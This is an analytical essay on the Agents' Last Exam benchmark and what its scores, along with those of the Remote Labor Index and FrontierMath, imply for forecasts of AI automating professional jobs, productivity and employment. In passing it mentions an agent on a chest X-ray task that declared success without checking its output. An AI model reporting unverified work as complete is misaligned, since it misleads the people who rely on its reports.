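The main gap in the evidence is how fast agents are improving, which one set of scores from a single month can't show. Sun seems to accept this, saying in the July article by The College Fix that it was too early to judge the pace of improvement. Sun also expected agents' limitations to shrink and routine jobs to be disrupted first. An outside commentator in the same article saw a trend towards full automation. By then, Berkeley RDI had reported a full pass rate of 30.6% for a newer model.

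Agents' Last Exam predicts in its section on broader impact that better data and training methods will improve agents. It also warns that agents may reshape the labour market, particularly entry-level jobs held by people with degrees. Kahan read the paper as comfort for worried workers, but the paper does not draw that conclusion.

The same inference has held up poorly once before. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, wrote for Semafor that despite all the talk of AI replacing people at work, the study suggested the technology "couldn't if it tried". That was a fair description of the agents available that month. Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, scored 15.8%, more than six times as high, though the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer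 models stronger harnesses, so the gain isn't all due to the models. Anyone who had taken the 2.5% as a sign that little would change for years would have been surprised within a year. But Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on 84% of the projects, so someone who had concluded only that freelancers were safe until the following summer would have been mostly right.

The best version of this view seems to rest on the remaining obstacles rather than on low scores. An agent that does a job without a person must be right nearly every time, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove. A rise from 24% to 60% is therefore weak evidence of how long it will take to get from 95% to 99%. In September, after the July score was out, the blogger Trent (2026) wrote in *Agentic AI Evaluation That Matches Real Work*, in almost the same words as Song: "Useful agents are here. Reliable workers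 are not automatic." Trent also asks whether an agent can check its own output "instead of announcing success", and the agent with the X-rays did not check its output.

This version is hard to test with ALE because nobody has said what full pass rate would count as job-ready. When a listener at the June talk asked whether the test would still be needed once agents reached 95%, Sun replied that its purpose would shift to confirming that agents were ready for deployment, but gave no threshold. There may be no single threshold, because some jobs tolerate more errors than others. A studio might accept an animation agent that gets one clip in ten wrong, since a bad clip is easy to spot and redo. A factory could not accept that error rate from an agent that programs its cutting machines, because a faulty program might crash the tool into the part.

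## The view that low first scores rise quickly

People who expect AI to automate professional work soon can accept all the June scores and still give them little weight. Test-makers look for tasks that current systems fail, because a new test on which the best agents already score 90% is of little use for tracking progress. The first score therefore mostly reflects how hard the makers chose to make the test. How soon agents pass the test depends on how fast they improve, and they improved very fast on several recent tests.

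Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) support the first half of this argument in *We tried to automate Epoch*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. They say that benchmarks often compare new systems with earlier AI rather than with how well people do the work.

ALE fits that description only partly, because a task can meet its admission standards whether or not agents fail it. Selection helps explain the score of zero on the Last-Exam tier, which Sun and colleagues keep for long-term headroom, but it explains much less of the 24.0% overall score. The Full-Spectrum tier is probably the least affected by selection, and Codex with GPT-5.5 still passed only 22.7% of it.

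A first score of 24.0% is also not especially low. The best first scores were 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index and about 5% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest precedent for ALE. Both tests use projects that practitioners had already finished, and both ask for the whole product. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 550 pieces of past work from 358 Upwork freelancers, added some from elsewhere and kept 240 after review. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's product. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

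The Remote Labor Index left out physical work, work that requires a conversation with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. These filters are based on what an evaluator can judge, and the average working time of the remaining projects matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Deliberate selection of hard tasks therefore seems to explain less of the first score of 2.5% than the argument assumes. Agents did badly on a fairly ordinary range of freelance projects and later improved, which is a more useful precedent for ALE's broader tiers than a test built from tasks that AI had failed.

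The index uses human evaluators, who agree with each other more than 94% of the time. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that it had tuned on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. Relying on that judge would have made progress look much faster than it was.

| Published | Best agent's model or product | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Odds of acceptable work |
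|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 0.026 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 0.043 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 0.19 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 0.70 |

The newest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the project counts are each rate multiplied by 240. Some reports, including Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, give 16.1% for July instead of 15.8%. A July article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan said that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Since 16.1% of 218 is about 35 and 15.8% of 240 is about 38, the 15.8% figure probably includes the remaining 22 projects, three of which passed.

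Better models were not the only change between October and July. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where needed. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work as a demanding client would, until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. Without a run of the old models in the new setup, nobody can say how much each change contributed. But Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with the critic, and Fable 5 scored 15.8% against 8.3%. (Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more per word.)

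Other models' scores also rose. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 8.3% and 6.3%. In November, Anthropic's comparison put the newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. A forecast based on 41.3% relies on one very strong model, but these two newer models also scored more than twice as high as the older ones.

### What the same pace would mean for ALE

The last column of the table gives the odds of success, p / (1 − p), where p is the automation rate as a fraction. We use odds because percentage points understate early progress. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of past forecasts, Todd (2026) admits to having missed this at first. On the Remote Labor Index the odds grew about 27-fold in a little over a year, doubling roughly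 every 2.6 months.

If the odds of a full pass on ALE grew at that pace from June 2026, the pass rate would rise from 24.0% to almost 90% by June 2027. If the pass rate instead rose by about three percentage points a month, as scores on the Remote Labor Index did, it would reach only about 61%. Neither number is a forecast, and scores on the two tests need not rise at the same pace. The numbers differ only because they assume different growth curves, and one year of data on one test can't show which curve is right.

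The choice matters even more at high scores. If the odds kept doubling every 2.6 months, an agent would go from 95% to 99% in about six months. If the last few per cent of tasks require something that models lack, that gain could take years. A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is too low to show which will happen.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

Scores on FrontierMath, a test run by Epoch AI, kept rising until they were nearly perfect. When Tier 4, the set of its hardest problems, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The rise took only 14 months, so the low first score was not a sign that success was far away.

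Mathematics has advantages that most office work lacks, though. A mathematical problem usually fits on a page and contains everything needed to solve it, whereas an engineer's task involves files, specialised programs and unwritten trade habits. Computers can also check many mathematical answers quickly, so a developer can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Doing the same for mould filling would mean running a slow professional simulation for each attempt, and a marketing plan may have no correct answer to check against.

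ALE falls between the two. Agents must work with files and professional software, but every task has a checkable result. ALE scores could therefore follow the pattern of mathematics scores more closely than AI performance on other office work does.

In mathematics, high test scores did go with useful ability. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had half expected models to learn to answer test problems without getting much better at mathematics, but the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries turned out to be small.

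### Whether a checkable test speeds up progress

Sun and colleagues give a reason to expect ALE's own scores to rise. They write that progress in a field "tends to accelerate" once the field has a verifiable and widely used test, and that deployment often follows. Their example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers competed on. Such a test gives researchers a common target and quickly shows which methods work. The group believes that finance, law, electrical engineering and manufacturing had no comparable tests, and that ALE should supply them.

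The mechanism is plausible and matches Sun's account of how laboratories train for a new test. But a single example can't show how often it works, and the causation may partly run the other way, since researchers tend to adopt a test when a field starts to look tractable. ImageNet also supplied the photographs that models learned from, whereas ALE keeps about nine-tenths of its tasks private, so developers who want to train on similar work have to find their own experts.

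Rising scores can also mislead forecasters if developers train for the test, because ability outside it may rise less. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a high-school student specifically for the SAT. ALE's plan to rotate private tasks into the public set protects against memorised answers, but less so against agents that have practised the same kinds of task.

### Forecasts of automated AI research and of all professional work

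The best-known forecasts of fast automation mostly start from AI research. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published two forecasts that are easy to confuse. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They separately give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Only the second forecast is about the kind of work in ALE, and it is much less certain.

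Lifland and colleagues drew their main evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

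They then projected several trends forward. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill in choosing what to try, gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. They also extended the growth in the speedup that staff report from using AI, which gives mid-2028, but they note that such reports may be too optimistic. Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated the company's research tasks gives late 2027. All of these trends concern work inside AI companies, and none of the methods they summarise uses ALE scores.

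The forecast for white-collar work depends on an extra step, in which automated researchers speed up AI development and soon produce systems that can do everything else. Modest ALE scores in 2026 are only weak evidence against this forecast, because it doesn't assume that agents will keep improving at today's pace until they can do every office job. Low scores at the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence against it.

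The AI Futures Project has changed its dates a good deal in one year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in their original method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The method relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of coding task AI can complete, measured in human working time. They did not know what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to project how much AI speeds up programmers, with revenue as another check.

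The time horizon would be an even weaker basis for forecasting other office work, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, success rates on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. In July, agents still could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

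Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027. In the June 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that AI went from below a child's level to expert level in many domains within a few years, and that the step from expert to better than any human should be shorter, as it was in chess and Go. Alexander also expects adoption to lag behind ability, so the 25% is not a forecast that people will lose those jobs by 2027.

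Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That date is for AI in general, not for reaching a particular score on ALE or automating a particular share of jobs.

Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this to imply AI that could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, even if there were too few chips to automate them all at once. Redwood Research would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do this by the start of July 2027. ALE doesn't cover the vast majority of these jobs, but a full pass rate still near 30% on that date would make the prediction very hard to defend.

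### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd expected faster progress than most in forecasts made in August 2025 for a panel called LEAP, but these were also too low. Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026, and it was 94% by September. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and the best model reached 53% a year before then.

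Forecasters' record on the economy is more mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters should probably raise their predictions for ALE because they have been too cautious about test scores, but that isn't a reason to raise their predictions for job losses by as much.

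Company leaders were the main group Todd found too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. Todd does not extend this pattern to longer forecasts, but if it held for them, Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast for about 2027 would come true between early 2027 and early 2031.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, reports a worse record. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, four were wrong. Those four said that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

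Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and the tally counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Still, the tally partly resembles Todd's. The prediction about a test with a definite score came true on time, while those about coding, radiology and agents at work did not.

### Whether the precedents were picked because they were solved

FrontierMath is famous partly because AI solved it so quickly. People cite tests like it to argue that low scores don't last, and they have less reason to mention a test whose scores hardly rose. A forecaster who looks only at solved tests will think every low score is about to rise.

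This objection has more force against FrontierMath than against the Remote Labor Index. Sun and colleagues name the index, together with OpenAI's GDPval, as one of the two tests closest to ALE because of the kind of work it contains. Someone choosing a precedent on that basis would have picked the index before knowing that it would reach 41.3%. The LEAP questions also partly answer the objection, since the panel members had to commit to numbers before the results came in. The organisers might have favoured tests on which they expected scores to rise, but the forecasters knew which tests had been chosen and still guessed too low.

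AI's progress looks steadier across a broader sample of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI's work from experienced workers. They found broad, continuous improvement and little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow sets of tasks. The sample includes only tasks that a language model can address in text, so the result doesn't cover work like mould simulation. Within that range, though, it counts against the idea that AI improves only on a few famous tests. It also suggests that some sudden rises on tests come from scoring whole projects as pass or fail, because steady improvement can bring many projects up to the passing standard at about the same time.

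Before the July update, progress on the Remote Labor Index would have looked slow, with the best result rising from six acceptable projects to ten. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare two AI products for the same project and choose the one closer to success. Newer models improved steadily on this measure, even while nearly all of them failed against the freelancers. ALE's mean score can similarly show progress on its harder tasks.

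Epoch's tests of AI on its own work are the closest thing to a counterexample. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI a set of tasks from Ho's own job, and it failed all of them. By October, Hong and colleagues had reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks that included graphic design and research planning. This looks like another fast rise, although the tasks had changed. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Nine months is too short to conclude that models will be slow to meet that standard, but none of those tested had met it even after models went from failing every task to earning about two-thirds of the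 credit.

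## The view that test scores say little about when jobs are automated

Some researchers and economists think employers could keep people in most of the jobs ALE covers for years after an agent had passed every task. They reject the assumption that ALE scores track how close AI is to doing people's jobs. People usually make that assumption whether they expect the scores to stay low or to rise quickly.

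The best-known critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call their position "AI as normal technology". In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take all jobs. A slide in Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* reads, "Model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful". Both remarks are about AI tests in general, not ALE.

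The Carnegie Endowment's map of the jobs debate sorts participants by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably and how strong they think the forces that create new jobs are. It places Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu among "the patient" and Dario Amodei among "the alarmed". ALE scores are evidence about when AI will complete work tasks reliably, but not about the strength of job creation.

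### The parts of a job outside the test

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for mistakes. They argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged. They cite a 2019 paper summarizing earlier studies, in which estimates of the share of time developers spend coding ranged from 9% to 61%.

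In the keynote, Narayanan put the middle layer at perhaps a third of software work. If AI makes a share s of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before, the same people can produce at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as much. For s = 1/3 that is 1.5 times. A perfect coding agent would then let a team do half as much again, and every position on the team would still have a person in it.

ALE mostly tests the middle layer, because each task comes with the decisions already made. No client changes the request halfway through, and nobody holds the agent responsible if a mould it simulated turns out badly.

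Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three tasks from Anson Ho's job that AI failed in February of that year: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, and writing a newsletter article. Ho gave AI even odds of rebuilding the website by late 2027, moving the article by mid-2028 and writing one by about the end of 2028, but expected to keep the job for some years after that. If AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for instance, the staff would contribute by asking good follow-ups during the recording instead. Ho concludes that forecasters who say a job "is just" some task, and then predict when AI can do that task, will usually predict the job's automation too early.

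Matthias Mertens, whose study of worker ratings found that AI improved steadily across thousands of tasks, holds a similar view. In comments published by MIT Sloan, he expected models to be extremely capable on many tasks by the end of the decade, but said that many jobs include some tasks models can't do, so firms would probably divide the work between people and AI.

These are good reasons not to infer a date for job automation from a test of tasks. They don't show that the date is distant, and Ho expects the last bottlenecks to disappear eventually. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that better models alone will never remove the outer layers. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it, so the valuable decisions become those where human judgement still adds something. Societies can also choose to keep people answerable for the work through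 liability law and professional norms.

Liability rules protect fewer jobs than they seem to. A law might require an accountant to sign the accounts without requiring the firm to employ the five junior accountants who prepared them. If the signing accountant could check an agent's work as easily as theirs, the firm could meet the legal requirement with only that accountant.

### How much a 60% success rate saves

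How easily that accountant can check the work therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours by hand, an agent gets it right 60% of the time, and the person redoes from scratch every attempt found to be wrong. The table shows four employers whose agents all have that success rate.

| Situation | Hours checking | Hours redoing | Average hours per task | Wrong work delivered |
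|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are easy to see | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | None |
| Errors are hard to see | 5 | 4 | 9 | None |
| A quick check catches half the errors | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 20% |
| The agent fails only on known kinds of task | 0 | 4 | 4 | None |

The agent saves 55% of the working time when its errors are easy to see, as in a botched animation, but 10% when they are as hard to spot as those in the chest X-ray task. The employer who checks carelessly saves the most time of the four, because undetected errors take no time to fix. A firm that measured only hours would consider this its most successful use of AI, even though one client in five receives bad work.

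The last row comes from a distinction Narayanan draws. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. An employer can give the first agent the tasks it always completes and stop checking them, but would have to check everything the second agent does. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks the Princeton team had looked into separated the two cases. ALE's full pass rate doesn't either. Sun and colleagues ran some harness-model pairs three times, but they report how much the average score varied, not whether the agent passed the same tasks each time.

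Narayanan's team has tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They looked at whether agents were consistent, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell from their own record that they had failed, and failed in recoverable ways. On two benchmarks, accuracy rose sharply across roughly 24 months of models from three leading companies, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Models from the autumn of 2026 may do better. An agent that could flag its own failures would be especially valuable, because it would move an employer from the 9-hour row of the table towards the 4-hour row even if it passed no more tasks.

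### Whether a saturated test would show readiness

Sun and colleagues are much more confident about what high scores would show. They write that if AI saturates tests like ALE, it will be able to perform the workflows they test "at a level sufficient for real industrial adoption". They call the gap between AI's test results and its small economic effect "largely an evaluation problem", because the usual tests have not measured long, valuable professional work.

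OpenAI's GDPval gives reason to doubt that claim. Hundreds of experts helped make its tasks realistic, yet Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it while AI's economic effects remained muted. Ho attributes this gap to the need for quick, regular grading, which favours tidy tasks with clear endings. The same constraint applies to ALE, which includes only work with a checkable result.

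The Berkeley group can reasonably reply that ALE's tasks are longer than GDPval's and require professional software, and that matching an expert on average still leaves many deliverables worse than the expert's. An agent that earned full credit on nearly every ALE task would have met a considerably higher standard. The group's claim is also about ability and gives no date. On economic effects, they say only that progress on the test "may begin to register".

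Narayanan disagrees with them mainly about what happens after AI becomes able to do the work. In the keynote, Narayanan compared AI with electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left the rest of the factory unchanged, which worked poorly. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which took 40 years. Narayanan expects the equivalent rearrangement for AI to take decades and says it has barely started, even in software. But this is one historical case, and an agent that runs on computers a firm already owns should spread faster than machinery the firm has to buy and install.

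Narayanan adds that the argument holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that builds its own successors, which is close to what the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. Even then, Narayanan doubts that people would lose their jobs at once, because regulation, unwritten professional knowledge and the work of connecting AI to existing systems are obstacles outside the laboratory. The main question is whether very capable AI could overcome them much faster than people have. A perfect ALE score would not answer it, because no ALE task involves reorganising a firm.

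### Which jobs a test should sample

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks ALE tests the wrong mix of work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that profit most from the best models, so they call it a mistake to build a general test from shares of GDP or from the government's list of occupations. A follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), names ALE as an example of this mistake. SemiAnalysis's own test covers 11 domains, including chip design, finance, law, quantitative trading and software, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. Models also score low on this test, and the best score at its launch was 12%.

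The criticism only partly applies to ALE, which used the occupational list but states explicitly that it did not select industries by economic ranking.

This view is partly right, because an overall score can hide automation in individual fields. ALE's Full-Spectrum tier has one task for each of 55 fields, so every field counts equally. If agents could do all the work in five fields and none in the other 50, they would score about 9%, and a forecaster who looked only at that number would miss the effect on people working in those five fields.

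But revenue is a poor guide to how many jobs AI will affect. Chip designers and quantitative traders are expensive to employ and fairly few, so AI companies could earn a great deal from their employers without affecting most of the labour market. The industries that SemiAnalysis leaves out employ large numbers of office workers. Its selection suits an investor who wants to know where AI will make money first. ALE's broad sample is better for checking a prediction about "almost all jobs", provided that readers look at the results field by field.

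Kan and colleagues also argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. That may be true of small everyday tasks, but price is hardly an obstacle for the tasks in ALE. Those took experts days, and running an agent on one cost a few dollars, or about $15 with the most expensive model among the June leaders.

### What happened to output in software

By 2026, AI had advanced further in software than in any other profession, so software offers the best evidence of how much gains on single tasks carry over to the finished product.

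*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before they are merged) per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months to remove company-wide trends.

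The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests. After removing the trends, He and colleagues estimate a gain of 1.46 times at the April 2026 level of AI use. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used AI and larger after months of practice. It averaged 44% in newer parts of the codebase, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older parts.

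Checking became the bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The company then gave much of the checking to AI, which fits their account less well. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that AI can compress the delivery layer too, and within months rather than decades. The evidence is limited because reversals don't capture security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

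The company doesn't seem to have needed fewer people. Its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code by the end. Some were probably managers who had rarely written code before.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since the company set no limits on AI spending and had many new projects. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so other changes in how they worked could explain part of the gain. The study also counts changes to code rather than what customers received.

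Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the output further. They combined more than 100,000 developers' public activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had them. As a check, they ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI.

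With every kind of AI tool in the study, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), 2.5 times as many pull requests, and 1.3 times as many releases, and they worked on 1.5 times as many projects. People usually quote the increase in commits, as a 180% rise. The number of new apps rose across four large app marketplaces combined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

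Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between the two. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because such agents can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%.

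Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with what economists call weak links. When a product needs several steps, the slowest step limits the whole. They estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a single stage that combines AI output A and human effort H with equal weight, this gives

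output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by 26%. Once AI produces twice as much, further improvement at the same step adds very little to output, and the next large gain has to come from the human stage. Similarly, a rise in ALE scores from 60% to 90% could add little to what firms produce if deciding and checking still took as long as before.

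The estimate reflects the tools and habits of 2022 to 2026, and it would change if AI took over more of the later stages, as it did with code review at the company that He and colleagues studied. The data also leave out most software that firms write for their own use, and they count releases without measuring whether each one contained more.

### What has happened to employment

Higher output per worker doesn't by itself determine how many workers a firm keeps. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor g and competition passes the whole saving on to customers as lower prices. If ε is the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%, employment changes by a factor of about

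g^(ε − 1).

For g = 1.3 and ε = 0.5, employment falls by 12%. If ε is 1.5 instead, it rises by 14%. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly responsive to price, so cheaper software could mean more engineers. They contrast software with food, since people can eat only so much. ALE might one day help estimate g for a profession, but it contains no information about ε.

This calculation doesn't require an agent to finish a task. A gain of 1.3 can come from agents that do the first part of many jobs well and leave the rest to people. In June, Codex with GPT-5.5 earned partial credit on many tasks it didn't pass, and some of that work could have saved a professional time. AI can therefore change employment in a field even when its full pass rate there is close to zero.

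Firms can cut jobs before AI does any of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. They also think many employers blame AI for cuts that have other causes. When Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, its chief executive gave AI as the main reason, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division.

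These habits make counts of AI layoffs hard to interpret. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, and sets against them 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. The layoffs average about 5,000 a month, but there were only about 1,200 in October 2026, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, so the count doesn't show a steady rise. Faisal (2026) points out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman has not shown how it counts. The figure is best read as a record of what people said caused the layoffs.

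Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a box for firms to tick if AI was involved. By late May 2026, only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers (0.2%), according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The true share could be higher because firms may avoid the box for fear of bad publicity, while Goldman's total could be too high.

Layoffs might not follow AI's abilities closely. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In November, Goldman described the layoff wave as delayed and expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If Briggs is right, the timing of cuts depends on recessions as well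 as on better models, and a sudden wave of cuts would be poor evidence that AI had just become good enough to replace people.

Slower hiring is a more likely early sign of automation than layoffs, since a firm can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment of US software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study did not count people who went to work for themselves.

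Young workers seem most affected. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as software and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. It contrasts this with a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for such entry-level jobs had started to weaken earlier, so AI may have deepened a decline that began for another reason.

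Call-centre work is also exposed to AI, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that some economists expected AI to support employment there by making workers more productive. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that AI lets firms trade labour across borders more easily because it reduces the language barrier. If so, AI could remove call-centre jobs in one country and add them in another. ALE scores would be of little use in predicting either change, because a phone call with a customer rarely leaves a file that a script can compare with an expert's.

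## How fast the scores have risen since June 2026

The best full pass rate on ALE's original public tasks rose from 24.0% in June 2026 to at least 38.2% by autumn. On v1.1, the later version of the set, the best score so far is 47.5%. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, because v1.1 has fewer tasks and most agents that ran on both scored higher on it.

### The original task set

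| Harness and model | Model released | Full pass rate | Tasks passed, of 152 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 24.0% | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 30.6% | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | By early September | 32.2% | 49 | 55.9 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 34.2% | 52 | 59.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 38.2% | 58 | 63.2 |

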